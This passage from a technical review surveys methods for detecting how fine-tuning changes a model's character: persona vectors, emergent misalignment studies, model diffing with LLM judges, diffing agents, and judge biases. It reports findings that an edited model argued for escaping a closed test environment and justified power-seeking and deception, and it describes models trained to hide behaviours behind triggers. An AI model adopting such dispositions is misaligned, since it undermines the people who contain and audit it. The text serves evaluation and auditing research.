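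The monitor assumes that a direction found in the base model still represents the same trait after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) provides some evidence for this. The study extracted vectors for "evil", "sycophantic", "impolite" and "humorous" from 17 pretraining snapshots of OLMo 3 7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and they could still steer the finished assistant. Their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3, so an early vector can still work even after the trait's direction has rotated a long way. A second model, Apertus 8B, gave similar results.

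Moskvoretskii and colleagues also applied the vectors after each stage of the fine-tuning that turned OLMo into an assistant. The first stage, which trained the model to imitate example answers, weakened only the effect of the "impolite" vector. The next stage, which trained it on preferences between pairs of answers, weakened the effects of "evil" and "sycophantic". A final stage of reinforcement learning changed little. These results measure how much a trait changes when the model is pushed along that trait's vector, not how much of the trait the model shows on its own.

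A shift along a persona vector is best treated as a reason to examine the model's answers. Ong and colleagues found that the geometry of directions explained little of steering's effect on behaviour, and fine-tuning can change a model in ways that a direction at one layer doesn't capture. Testers must also name a trait in advance to measure a shift in it. Developers can use the same vectors during training to keep a trait from growing, although Tang and colleagues found that this can change how the model responds to harmful requests.

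### Where 53 traits start

How far a trait can shift in fine-tuning depends partly on its starting level. Zeng and colleagues measured the starting levels of their 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They did not test how fine-tuning changes these levels, so their results are a baseline for that test.

The researchers scored each trait from 0 to 100 without steering, then steered the model towards it at increasing strengths. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and the strongest steering added no more than 10 points. A steerable trait started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. An intractable trait started below 70 and barely changed, or had no usable steering vector.

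| Group of traits | Number | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, and "evil" unclassified |
| Elementary school teacher | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agent | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

Natural traits were mostly the ones developers want. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable, including all six that were natural in both models. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural. Steering gains were largest for hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

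Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering changes traits that depart from a model's defaults but mostly leaves the defaults alone. The scale exaggerates this contrast, because traits with high starting scores have little room to rise. The researchers also steered traits only upwards, so the audit doesn't show how easily a default such as empathy could be lost. Another weakness is that gpt-oss-20b judged all the answers, including its own, although on three traits its scores followed the same trends as those of GPT-4.1-mini. Developers fine-tuning one of these models can watch for falls in the default traits and rises in the others, since those scores have room to move that way.

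The standard procedure produced no vector for the "evil" trait because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed to build one. The researchers instead took a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model, and this vector brought out the trait in the original. A developer who wants to monitor the most dangerous traits may therefore need a less restricted copy of the model to build the vectors.

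### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of narrow training that changes broad attributes. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on insecure code. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to open-ended prompts, including ones as simple as "I am bored". A programming test would have found only that the model wrote insecure code, as its training data did, and a multiple-choice exam would not have let it offer unprompted bad advice.

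Models trained on insecure code often gave incoherent answers to general questions, so later researchers switched to other narrow subjects, such as risky financial advice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared several of these datasets, mainly on Qwen models with 32 billion weights. They asked the models 24 questions from the earlier research, 320 questions about harmful behaviour and 1,414 everyday questions, each 50 or 100 times. LLM judges scored how harmless the answers were.

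One comparison separates the effect of the training data's content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Researchers took chemistry questions from an online forum and trained one version of a model on the most upvoted answers and another on the most downvoted. Both versions became broadly misaligned, but the one trained on downvoted answers was worse. Since the questions were the same, the extra misalignment must come from the answers. The misalignment in the other version suggests that fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety training even when the examples are good. Because people wrote all the answers, hidden traces of another AI system's character in the training text can't be the only cause.

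The effect is broad, but its size varies by question. Average harmlessness could range from 73 for one question to 99 for another, and the 24 earlier questions in their original form almost always produced the most misaligned answers. Those questions are good for detecting the effect, but an ordinary user would notice it less often than their results suggest.

Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell, or in other words, as the model learned to reproduce the narrow data more closely. One dataset can therefore look safer than another only because the model learned less from it. The researchers tried several schedules for the size of the training steps to see if the model could learn the financial advice equally well with less harm elsewhere, but found no meaningful improvement.

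They then tested how well one could predict which questions would go wrong. The pre-trained model's score on a question had an average correlation of only 0.30 with the score after fine-tuning, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The activations for each question before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation. These predictions can help in choosing which prompts to test most heavily, but fitting them requires scored answers from a fine-tuned model, so they can't replace the first round of testing.

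### When training stays narrow

Anthropic's experience with Claude seems to be the opposite. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written in December, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a few thousand bad examples can spoil a model's character, it is odd that deliberate efforts to improve it often have such limited effects.

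Part of the conflict may come from different standards of success, since harm matters even if it appears only sometimes, but a good trait has to be dependable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* put broad misalignment at 27.7%, which counted as a dramatic spread although most answers were still acceptable. If a developer trained an assistant to be honest and honesty improved in 27.7% of new situations, the developer would call the training narrow.

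How far a change spreads also depends on the training data. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes training a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas that resembled one of the company's safety tests. The model misbehaved less on that test, but separate automated audits showed no reduction in misbehaviour. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs did improve behaviour in very different situations. Examples close to a test may teach a model how to handle that kind of test, while explanations and stories describe a character that applies elsewhere. Similarly, training on prompts like those in a descriptor suite can improve the suite's scores without improving the model.

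A third possibility is that the effects of training spread to prompts the model already represents much like the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test prompts in similar directions. At the last token of the prompt, the shifts were more alike where the two sets of activations had overlapped before fine-tuning. This is only a correlation. It would explain why a persona learned in chat carries over to other chats, as Maiya and colleagues found, but might fail when the same model works as an agent.

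A matched experiment could decide between these explanations. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on good answers and another on bad answers to the same questions, until both had learned their data equally well. The traits measured would need equal room to rise or fall at the start. Researchers would then test both copies on prompts increasingly distant from the training subject, from near-identical questions to agent tasks, and report the size of each change separately from the share of prompts on which it appeared. If good and bad traits spread equally far, the apparent conflict comes mostly from standards and choice of data, but if bad traits still spread further, the models themselves are easier to corrupt than to improve.

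## How can testers find changes that no list of descriptors names?

Testers using a list of descriptors can only detect changes that somebody thought to name. A tester checking ten factual edits would have had no reason to list "brings up Belarus". Testers can find such changes by giving the original and edited models the same prompts, having a language model describe how the answers differ, and checking each description on new prompts. This is one kind of model diffing, which means comparing two models without deciding beforehand what to look for.

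Two earlier methods did part of this. Report Cards, from 2024, produces prose summaries of a model's behaviour. VibeCheck, from 2025, looks for the "vibes" that distinguish two models and checks whether they predict which model wrote a text. Pope and colleagues object that neither method controls the prompts closely enough. If one summary is based on answers about cooking and the other on answers about law, the summaries will differ even for identical models. Pope and colleagues also consider the statistical checks too weak for small side effects, where false alarms are a serious risk.

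### From paired answers to a tested description

Pope and colleagues start with a prompt bank, a large collection of prompts sorted into groups by subject. They used three.

| Prompt bank | What the model has to do | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Respond to statements of opinion or character, 1,000 in each category, and explain whether it would say them | 135 |
| BOLD | Finish sentences from Wikipedia about professions, gender, race, religion and politics | 50 |
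| TruthfulQA | Answer questions that invite a common misconception | 15 |

Persona came with its own categories. For the other two banks, the researchers computed an embedding of each prompt and grouped prompts with similar meanings. They then followed the same steps for every group:

1. Both models answer the prompts freely, in up to 112 tokens, or roughly 80 words.
2. GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and describes the main difference in about 100 words. This description is the hypothesis.
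3. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next 80B, acts as the judge. It gets the hypothesis and one answer to a new prompt from the same group, without the name of the model that wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the base model.
4. The researchers test whether the ratings separate the two models better than chance, with a correction for the number of hypotheses (the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure).

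The third step needs new prompts because GPT-5 wrote the hypothesis to fit the first 20 pairs. Those pairs would support it even if the difference were a coincidence.

The result for each hypothesis is an AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen answer from the base model higher than a randomly chosen answer from the modified model, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means the judge rated every base model answer higher than every modified model answer. Suppose the judge rates three answers from the base model 80, 60 and 55, and three from the modified model 70, 40 and 30. The base model's answer has the higher rating in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7 / 9 ≈ 0.78.

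More ratings make it possible to confirm weaker differences. If the judge is only guessing, the standard error of the AUC is about

1 / √(3N)

where N is the number of ratings. With 200 ratings it is 0.04. Under the strictest threshold for 135 hypotheses, an AUC would have to reach about 0.64 with 200 ratings or 0.60 with 400. The correction becomes more lenient when many hypotheses pass, so some weaker differences can also count.

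Pope and colleagues also calculate each hypothesis's AUC on the other groups of prompts, to find out whether a difference is local or general. Finally, GPT-5 sorts the confirmed hypotheses into themes. The themes are easier to read, but Pope and colleagues don't test them statistically.

### Recovering planted personas

To test whether the method can find a known change, the researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a copy instructed to answer as a particular kind of person, such as one interested in acquiring power. They planted 36 personas, one at a time, and ran the method four times for each. Each time, they excluded the prompts about the planted persona, which left 35 groups of prompts on other subjects. The persona could still affect answers to these prompts. For instance, when the persona was a believer in Hinduism, a statement about same-sex attraction led the model to talk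 about the Vedas and dharma.

In every run, at least one hypothesis described the planted persona, according to a separate LLM judge. This is easy to achieve, because each run had 35 chances and the judge disagreed with human raters on about a fifth of a sample of hypotheses. On average, 65% of the groups led to a matching hypothesis, which is a more informative result.

Recovery varied widely between personas. The wish to influence the world was recovered from 88% of groups, but opposition to LGBTQ rights from only 10%, probably because the model tended to avoid expressing it. Others, such as support for gun rights (46%), appeared mainly when a prompt touched on the subject. The statements against LGBTQ rights were among the best prompts for exposing other personas, revealing them in 87% of cases. Prompts on divisive subjects can therefore be useful even to a tester who isn't interested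 in the model's opinion on those subjects.

Planted personas are an easy test, however, because an instruction to play a character affects almost every answer. Nearly all groups produced a confirmed hypothesis, with an average AUC of 0.94. The effects of real modifications were much weaker.

### Distilled reasoning, ten edits and a forgotten wizard

Pope and colleagues then applied the method to three real modifications. The table gives the average number of confirmed hypotheses over three runs, with their average AUC in brackets.

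| Modification | Persona, out of 135 | BOLD, out of 50 | TruthfulQA, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Ten factual edits | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

The first modification, reasoning distillation, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the written-out reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The modified model reasoned step by step and rejected harm more consistently. It also stayed on the subject and described itself as an AI without goals of its own, while the original often wandered into anecdotes or spoke as a human with firm opinions. Pope and colleagues suggest that the effects of DeepSeek's training on human feedback carried over along with the reasoning. If the original was a plain text predictor with no training as an assistant, that may more simply explain part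 of the contrast. The modified model also sometimes brought in Chinese political themes, such as the "Chinese Dream", which few testers would have listed for a change meant to improve reasoning.

For the second modification, the researchers used ROME to make ten edits to Llama 3 8B. The edits worked by the usual measures. Accuracy on the new facts rose from 36% to 98%, and accuracy on paraphrases rose by the same amount. A conventional personality test, which only compares how probable "Yes" and "No" are as the first word of the reply, found almost no change. The average shift across the 135 Persona categories was about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer with only these results would have concluded that the edits had not changed the model's character.

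The free answers were clearly different, and one theme was topic drift. When BOLD prompts concerned film and television actors, the edited model often described them as political exiles, prisoners or victims of assassination, with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. The hypothesis describing this drift had an AUC of 0.88 on prompts about those actors and 0.56 on other subjects, but similar drift appeared with all three prompt banks. The edits are a plausible source. One gave Tirana, the Albanian capital, as a person's last home, another gave Tajikistan, and a third concerned a Soviet missile. But Belarus also became a frequent subject, although none of the edits mentioned it.

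The edited model also tended to turn a question into a questionnaire, with rating scales, diagnostic labels or an answer key. Pope and colleagues suspect that the question format of the editing data caused this.

A third theme was ethical drift, a greater willingness to pursue power and to justify harm or deception. For example, the original model described confining an AI to a closed test environment as a safety measure, while the edited model more often called it imprisonment and argued for escape. The yes-or-no test had measured a shift of only −0.011 on this subject.

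The evidence for ethical drift is weaker than for topic drift. Pope and colleagues' examples have AUCs between 0.58 and 0.61, so the judge ranked two answers correctly only about six times in ten. Each hypothesis also mentions several differences at once, and the judge may have recognised the edited model by its style rather than its ethics. These results are a good reason to test the model's ethics directly, but they do not measure how much its ethics changed.

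The third case was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With 400 ratings per hypothesis, none of the Persona hypotheses passed in any run, and TruthfulQA averaged less than one passing hypothesis per run. Only BOLD revealed a consistent side effect. The modified model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong, for example about the offices people held in a church. The effect was mild, with a maximum AUC of 0.64.

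The Persona prompts are about values and opinions, while completing a BOLD prompt such as "John Zaremba was an American actor most" requires facts about a named person. The unlearning probably weakened recall of such facts in general. A tester who used only the Persona prompts would have reported no side effects. None of the BOLD hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter either, so the method detected the damage to neighbouring knowledge but not the change the developers intended.

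Besides gaps in the prompt bank, the method can overlook rare failures and changes that develop over a conversation, because it covers only short answers to single messages. It also discards a real difference if GPT-5 swaps the two models when describing it, since the judge's ratings then point to the wrong model and the AUC falls below 0.5. This sometimes happened with TruthfulQA, where the models made different kinds of mistakes and the wording didn't make clear which model made which.

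### Plain descriptions or sparse-autoencoder features

A tester can count features inside a network instead of asking a language model what differs. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a legal term or an apology.

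*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches by giving each pair of models 1,000 real user messages from WildChat. In the description method, which resembles VibeCheck, a language model lists the differences in every pair of answers. A program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group in one sentence. In the feature method, a third model with a sparse autoencoder processes all the answers. The researchers select the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers, and a language model describes them.

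They then measured how well the hypotheses from both methods generalised to 500 new prompts. For each one, an LLM judge decided whether the described behaviour was stronger in the first model, the second or neither. This gives two scores:

frequency = prompts on which the behaviour distinguishes the models / all prompts

accuracy = prompts on which the hypothesis names the right model / prompts on which the behaviour distinguishes the models

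Earlier work combined how often a hypothesis applies and how accurate it is into one difference, which can be misleading. When Kempf and colleagues tested a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, one hypothesis was that it gave harmful advice. This was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of prompts, a difference of 3.4 percentage points. A hypothesis that applied to every prompt and was right 51.7% of the time would have the same difference (51.7 − 48.3), but it would deserve much less of a developer's attention because it would be hardly better than a coin toss.

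Other language models rated the hypotheses from 1 to 5 for interestingness and abstraction level. A hypothesis that is too specific applies to few answers, while one such as "gives better responses" is too general to act on. Kempf and colleagues consider these ratings useful for ranking hypotheses but not meaningful as absolute scores.

The two methods were about equal in accuracy, frequency and interestingness, but the descriptions were consistently more abstract than the feature method's findings. For example, when comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both methods detected that the newer version used more tables. The description said that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information", which scored 3.0 for abstraction. The feature method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw tables in plain text, and scored 1.33. A count confirmed that the share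 of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Each method also found changes that the other missed. Only the descriptions showed that the Qwen model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, while the features were better at detecting particular symbols and mathematical notation. Descriptions are a better starting point for a developer looking for side effects in tone or character, and they don't require a sparse autoencoder. Features are more useful for finding small changes in format, which a program can often then count without a judge.

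Many researchers instead apply sparse autoencoders or similar tools to the internals of the two models they are comparing. This can reveal tendencies that don't appear in ordinary conversation, but it can also produce false alarms. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and the tool may then report an old feature as new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore advises treating a feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which extends the approach to models with different designs, likewise presents it as a first step before validation. Anthropic warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of features, so testers still have to decide which ones matter.

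### Agents that choose their own prompts

Testers can't follow up on a suspicion with a fixed prompt bank. In a research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes diffing agents, language models that question two other models and decide what to ask next. An agent starts with an everyday request, such as asking for an email that declines a job offer. It has up to ten turns and can request five answers at a time from each model. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical, look for evidence against its own ideas, and report "no difference found" if none of those ideas holds up.

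The team ran the agent from 50 starting prompts on several pairs of Gemini models and spot-checked the results. When a user asked for an enthusiastic diary entry or speech, Gemini 3 Pro added emojis and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro often attached suicide helplines to refusals about weapons, even when nobody had mentioned self-harm. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote stories about brave people in various professions, the hero was always male and often named Elias Thorne. These models are successive products, but the procedure would be the same for comparing a model before and after one small modification.

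To measure false alarms, the team gave the agent two identical models, so any difference it reported had to be false. It seldom reported one. This test can't catch cases where the agent notices a real difference but describes it wrongly.

To measure hits, the team planted behaviours that appeared only under certain conditions, such as replying in French when the prompt had fewer than 30 words. An answer earned half a point for correctly describing the behaviour and half for the condition, but only a quarter for either part if the description was too narrow. The agent often found all or part of the planted change. In the French example, it received full marks for reporting that the model switched to English once prompts exceeded about 180 characters.

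The agent was better at identifying the changed behaviour than the condition that triggered it. In one case, a model changed its Python indentation only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the indentation but not the animals, so it scored 0.5. A developer with that report would know what had changed but might test the repair on the wrong prompts.

Comparing the modified model with the original clearly helps. A nearly identical agent with access to only the modified model did worse on almost every combination of behaviour and condition. The planted changes were subtle. One of them made answers about 10% longer, which an agent cannot detect without seeing the original answers.

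Agents that rely on their own judgement can report many false patterns. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, asked several kinds of agent to find, for example, when an image generator draws cats of a particular colour or when a language model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They then tested each reported pattern with 100 new queries. The false discovery rate (the expected share of reported patterns that are false alarms) was between about 40% and 95%, depending on the method.

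They then reserved half of each agent's queries to test statistically what it had found with the other half. This brought the rate down to around their target of 10%, but the agents also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. Most of these tasks involved one model rather than a pair, so the percentages may not apply to diffing agents. But the cause of the errors probably does apply, because an agent that samples five answers at a time can easily mistake a coincidence for a pattern. Google DeepMind's team expects that a separate validation agent would reduce false alarms.

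### Changes that the answers don't show

Both Kempf and colleagues and the diffing agents missed one planted change. Other researchers had trained Gemma 2 9B to assume that the user is a woman, for instance when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. Both teams instead found that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed. Kempf and colleagues also found more false facts in the answers, and Google DeepMind's agent found that the model no longer reminded users it was an AI when safety was at stake.

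Google DeepMind's team calls this a failure of the test model rather than of the agent, since the training had caused other, more obvious changes. That is a fair judgement of the agent, because the differences it reported seemed to be real. But a developer's model can also have a subtle harmful change hidden behind several obvious harmless ones. Kempf and colleagues checked their 1,000 WildChat messages and found that few gave the model an opportunity to reveal the assumption, and that its responses never stated it. A few questions about clothes or family roles might have revealed it.

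If a behaviour is rare rather than absent, a tester with access to both models' next-token probabilities can make it more common. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a technique called logit diff amplification. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The tester generates text with the scores

z = z_modified + α · (z_modified − z_base)

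where α sets the strength. Suppose the modification raised the score of a word by 1 and left the others unchanged. With α = 4, the word's score rises by another 4, which makes it about 55 times as likely relative to the other words. The resulting text shows where the modification was pushing, but not how often users would meet the behaviour.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports success with a similar method on a benchmark of 56 models, each trained to hide one of 14 behaviours. A second method, which keeps only the strongest direction in the change to the weights, greatly improved detection in models trained on synthetic documents. It helped little with models trained on example conversations, so testers with access to the weights may still miss the change.

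Methods that work token by token also tend to produce detailed findings. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) automatically finds contexts in which one model predicts text better than another, such as exclamation marks after emotional statements. Kempf and colleagues selected the tokens on which two models disagreed most and mainly found formatting differences. A tester interested in warmth or honesty would have to work out what such details mean for a whole answer.

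### Open search compared with a fixed list

Open search covers far more kinds of change than a fixed list, since a hypothesis can describe anything a language model detects. But testers still need to choose prompts carefully. In the Harry Potter case, an open search restricted to opinions missed the loss of facts, which a fixed list with a prompt about a named actor could have caught.

The cost of the open search is modest. Pope and colleagues spent about $0.09 per hypothesis on commercial models on average, or about $18 for the 200 hypotheses about each modification in one run. This excludes generating between 16,000 and 82,000 answers for each prompt bank. For the ten edits, the judge gave 200 × 200 = 40,000 ratings, compared with 16,000 comparisons in the earlier example with 40 descriptors. A developer could afford both the open search and the descriptor suite for an important release,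 but would probably not run the open search after every small adjustment.

A more serious drawback is that GPT-5 can bundle several differences into one hypothesis, because the easiest way to describe what separates two sets of answers is to list everything that differs. One hypothesis about the reasoning model covered anecdotes, sweeping claims, problematic opinions, step-by-step analysis and ethical limits. If such a hypothesis passes the test, at least one of the differences must be real, but the test doesn't show which.

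Shorter descriptions are clearer but can lose part of the signal. The full description of how the reasoning model handled statements about narcissism had an AUC of 0.90, while a hand-written summary of it had an AUC of 0.75.

Results are also hard to compare over time. Each run produces new hypotheses, and the number that pass depends on the settings. When Pope and colleagues replaced the judge with a Gemini model, the average number of confirmed hypotheses about the ten edits fell from 29 to 14 per prompt bank. The three modifications stayed in the same order, so the broad ranking is more reliable than the counts.

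The number of confirmed hypotheses also depends on how strongly the method discourages repetition. Pope and colleagues regularly tell GPT-5 which themes it has already covered. When they stopped doing this, more hypotheses passed but they overlapped more. The 108 confirmed hypotheses about the reasoning model are therefore not 108 separate side effects, and if the next version had 90, a developer could not conclude that it had changed less. Developers can compare versions on a fixed descriptor if they use the same definition, prompts and judge each time.

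### Turning a discovery into a descriptor

The two approaches work best in sequence, with open search supplying new entries for the fixed list. For example, one hypothesis about the ten edits was that, on statements about anxiety and mood, the original model told empathetic first-person stories, while the edited one sounded clinical and asked questions like those in a diagnostic test. The AUC was 0.73 on those prompts and 0.61 on others.

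A tester would first split this into separate descriptors: "clinical", "questionnaire-like" and "empathetic". Each then needs a definition. The one for "questionnaire-like" could be "Turns the message into a test or survey, for example with rating scales or a score. Low: responds to the message directly." The tester should use new prompts about mood, because the change appeared there, and ordinary user messages to find out how far it extends.

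The tester then compares the two models on the new prompts. These invented results are for 100 pairs of answers about mood, with each tie counting as half a win.

| Descriptor | Wins for edited model | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| questionnaire-like | 46 | 4 | 50 | 71% |
| clinical | 38 | 22 | 40 | 58% |
| empathetic | 30 | 34 | 36 | 48% |

The first change is clear, so "questionnaire-like" belongs in the suite. The second is borderline, and "clinical" needs more prompts before the tester decides whether to add it. There is no good evidence that the edited model became less empathetic, even though the hypothesis that mentioned empathy passed its test.

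If the developer has kept earlier versions of the model, the tester can score them on the new descriptor too. The tester then has past scores for comparison as soon as the descriptor is added, and may find that the habit began before the edits. Some new descriptors need more general wording before testers can reuse them. "Mentions Albania" fits one set of edits and would probably never apply to the next, but testers could use "drifts away from the user's subject" to detect the same kind of damage whatever the new facts are about.

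## How far can the measurements be trusted?

Nearly all the results so far depend on an LLM judge, so the most important check is whether people would reach the same verdicts. Jones and colleagues checked this on 200 comparisons from two of their phrase pairs, with questions such as which of two articles about remote work was more "unpleasant". Three people judged each comparison. They all agreed on 75%, and GPT-4 matched them on 97% of those.

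Over all 200 comparisons, GPT-4 matched the majority 84% of the time. It therefore matched the majority on only about 45% of the comparisons that divided people:

(0.84 − 0.75 · 0.97) / 0.25 ≈ 0.45

Raters could also answer "unsure", so 45% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Individual raters matched the majority 91% of the time, but this is a poor benchmark because each rater helps to form the majority. If raters were unanimous on 75% of items and split two against one on the rest, they would match the majority 0.75 + 0.25 · 2/3 ≈ 92% of the time.

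The test was also one-sided, with people finding the predicted change in 97% of the comparisons and GPT-4 in 86%. A judge that always picked the text written with the style word would therefore have matched people better than GPT-4 did. The check suggests that GPT-4 didn't inflate the success rates for these two pairs, but it provides little evidence about how GPT-4 handles an attribute that hasn't changed.

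Ong and colleagues compared their judge, Gemma 4 31B, with a second judge from the Qwen family and found a rank correlation of 0.93 over 34,840 scores. One author then rated 20 answers for each of 15 headline behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The team had set 0.70 as the lowest acceptable correlation, and only four behaviours reached it: detecting harmful intent (1.00), empathy (0.99), simplicity for a beginner (0.87) and using analogies (0.81). The lowest correlation was 0.30.

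A language model drafted the ratings for this human check and the author corrected them, which probably made agreement with another language model easier. But one person's unusual reading of a behaviour could also lower its correlation. The eleven failures leave the judge's scores on those behaviours without human support, though they don't prove that the judge was wrong.

### How two judges can agree and both be wrong

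Suppose two judges give high marks for empathy to any answer that opens with "I'm so sorry to hear that". Both will rate a stock apology above a plain reply that solves an upset customer's problem. Their scores could correlate perfectly even if every customer preferred the plain reply.

Language models are likely to share shortcuts like this because they learn from much of the same text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gives an example from rubric grading involving Jev, a model built to return decisions. On Jev's most confident errors, about 96% of the verdicts from LLM judges repeated its wrong answer, so a second judge would have caught almost none of those errors.

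Pooling many behaviours can also raise a correlation. Any two judges will agree that most answers contain no analogies, and such easy differences between behaviours may account for part of the 0.93 correlation. Developers need judges to detect a small difference between two answers to the same prompt, which is harder. Pope and colleagues also tried GPT-5-nano as the judge. Like the Gemini judge, it confirmed far fewer hypotheses about the ten factual edits.

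The remedy is to have people label some comparisons for every descriptor that matters. *DIAL* (2026) describes recent methods that combine a small human sample with many automatic labels. A simple version is

corrected win rate = judge's rate on all pairs + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the labelled pairs

If the judge gives the modified model a win rate of 60% on 200 pairs, ratings by people on 50 of those pairs can be used to correct it. If the win rate on those 50 is 62% according to the judge and 54% according to people, the corrected rate is 60 + (54 − 62) = 52%. The correction is rough, because with 50 pairs its standard error is about 6 points if people and the judge disagree on a fifth of them.

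### Position, family and halo

Position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears, has almost disappeared in the 2026 judges that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested. Older and smaller judges still have it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed 21 judges pairs of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick each position 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second text in both orders for 794 pairs and the first text in both orders for one pair.

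Cho and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the judge for their style words. If the styled and neutral replies came first equally often, position bias favoured neither but pulled every win rate towards 50%, so the real side effects may be larger than the published ones. Running each comparison in both orders, as in the 40-descriptor example, stops the bias from favouring one model, but a judge whose verdict often changes with the order will still miss small changes.

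Many judges also favour text from their own family of models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) warns that a raw difference in scores mixes this bias with differences in quality, since a strong model's answers may simply be better. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and still found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their families. In a medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were apparently responding to the text itself. The effect isn't universal. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favoured its family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, while a Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.8.

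If a judge model has a constant preference for one model family, the preference cancels out when the base and modified models both belong to that family. But it doesn't cancel out if the modification makes the answers more like the judge's own writing. This may have happened with Maiya and colleagues' personas, for which GLM 4.5 Air was both teacher and judge. Graded scoring doesn't avoid the problem, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence of family preference in rubric-based evaluation too. The safest choice is a judge from a family that produced neither the models nor their training data.

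In a halo effect, one noticeable trait influences the scores for others. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as a backer shifted a language model's ratings of business models by 12 to 13 percentage points. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes a similar confusion between text qualities such as fluency and relevance.

People have the same weakness, perhaps more strongly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how much the scores for different traits of an essay still moved together after allowing for real differences between essays. On two sets of essays, the medians for LLM judges were 0.19 and 0.37. The values for the two human raters were 0.36 and 0.47 on one set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. These numbers depend heavily on how they are calculated, so they can't serve as a benchmark for other studies.

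The halo effect may explain part of a result from TED, in which GPT-4 judged all of Llama's humorous texts more "inaccurate" than the neutral versions. Some of the texts may have contained more errors, but GPT-4 may also have counted jokes as false statements or rated facts as less accurate because the tone was flippant. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges consider one criterion at a time to reduce halo effects, and Ong and colleagues also scored each behaviour separately. This prevents one score from influencing the next, but the jokes can still affect the accuracy score because the judge reads them. A tester has to check the facts in the texts to find out whether humour makes a model less accurate.

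### People disagree too

Agreement between people limits how closely any judge can match them. Two of the authors of Pope and colleagues' study independently decided whether 60 hypotheses described a planted persona, which is a simpler question than whether a text is witty. They agreed on 77%. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

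Agreement between the two people was κ = 0.55, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The LLM judge agreed with them about as well: κ was 0.67 with one and 0.53 with the other.

Even one person's scores can change over time. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), experts rescored business proposals about three months after the first round. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. The percentages are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests a small sample.

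Written definitions are of limited help. Lin and colleagues edited a small model to imitate each of nine experts, and adding the expert's own written criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of them. They argue that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, and that their disagreements can reflect real differences in professional judgement. A written definition may likewise make a judge more consistent without capturing everything readers respond to.

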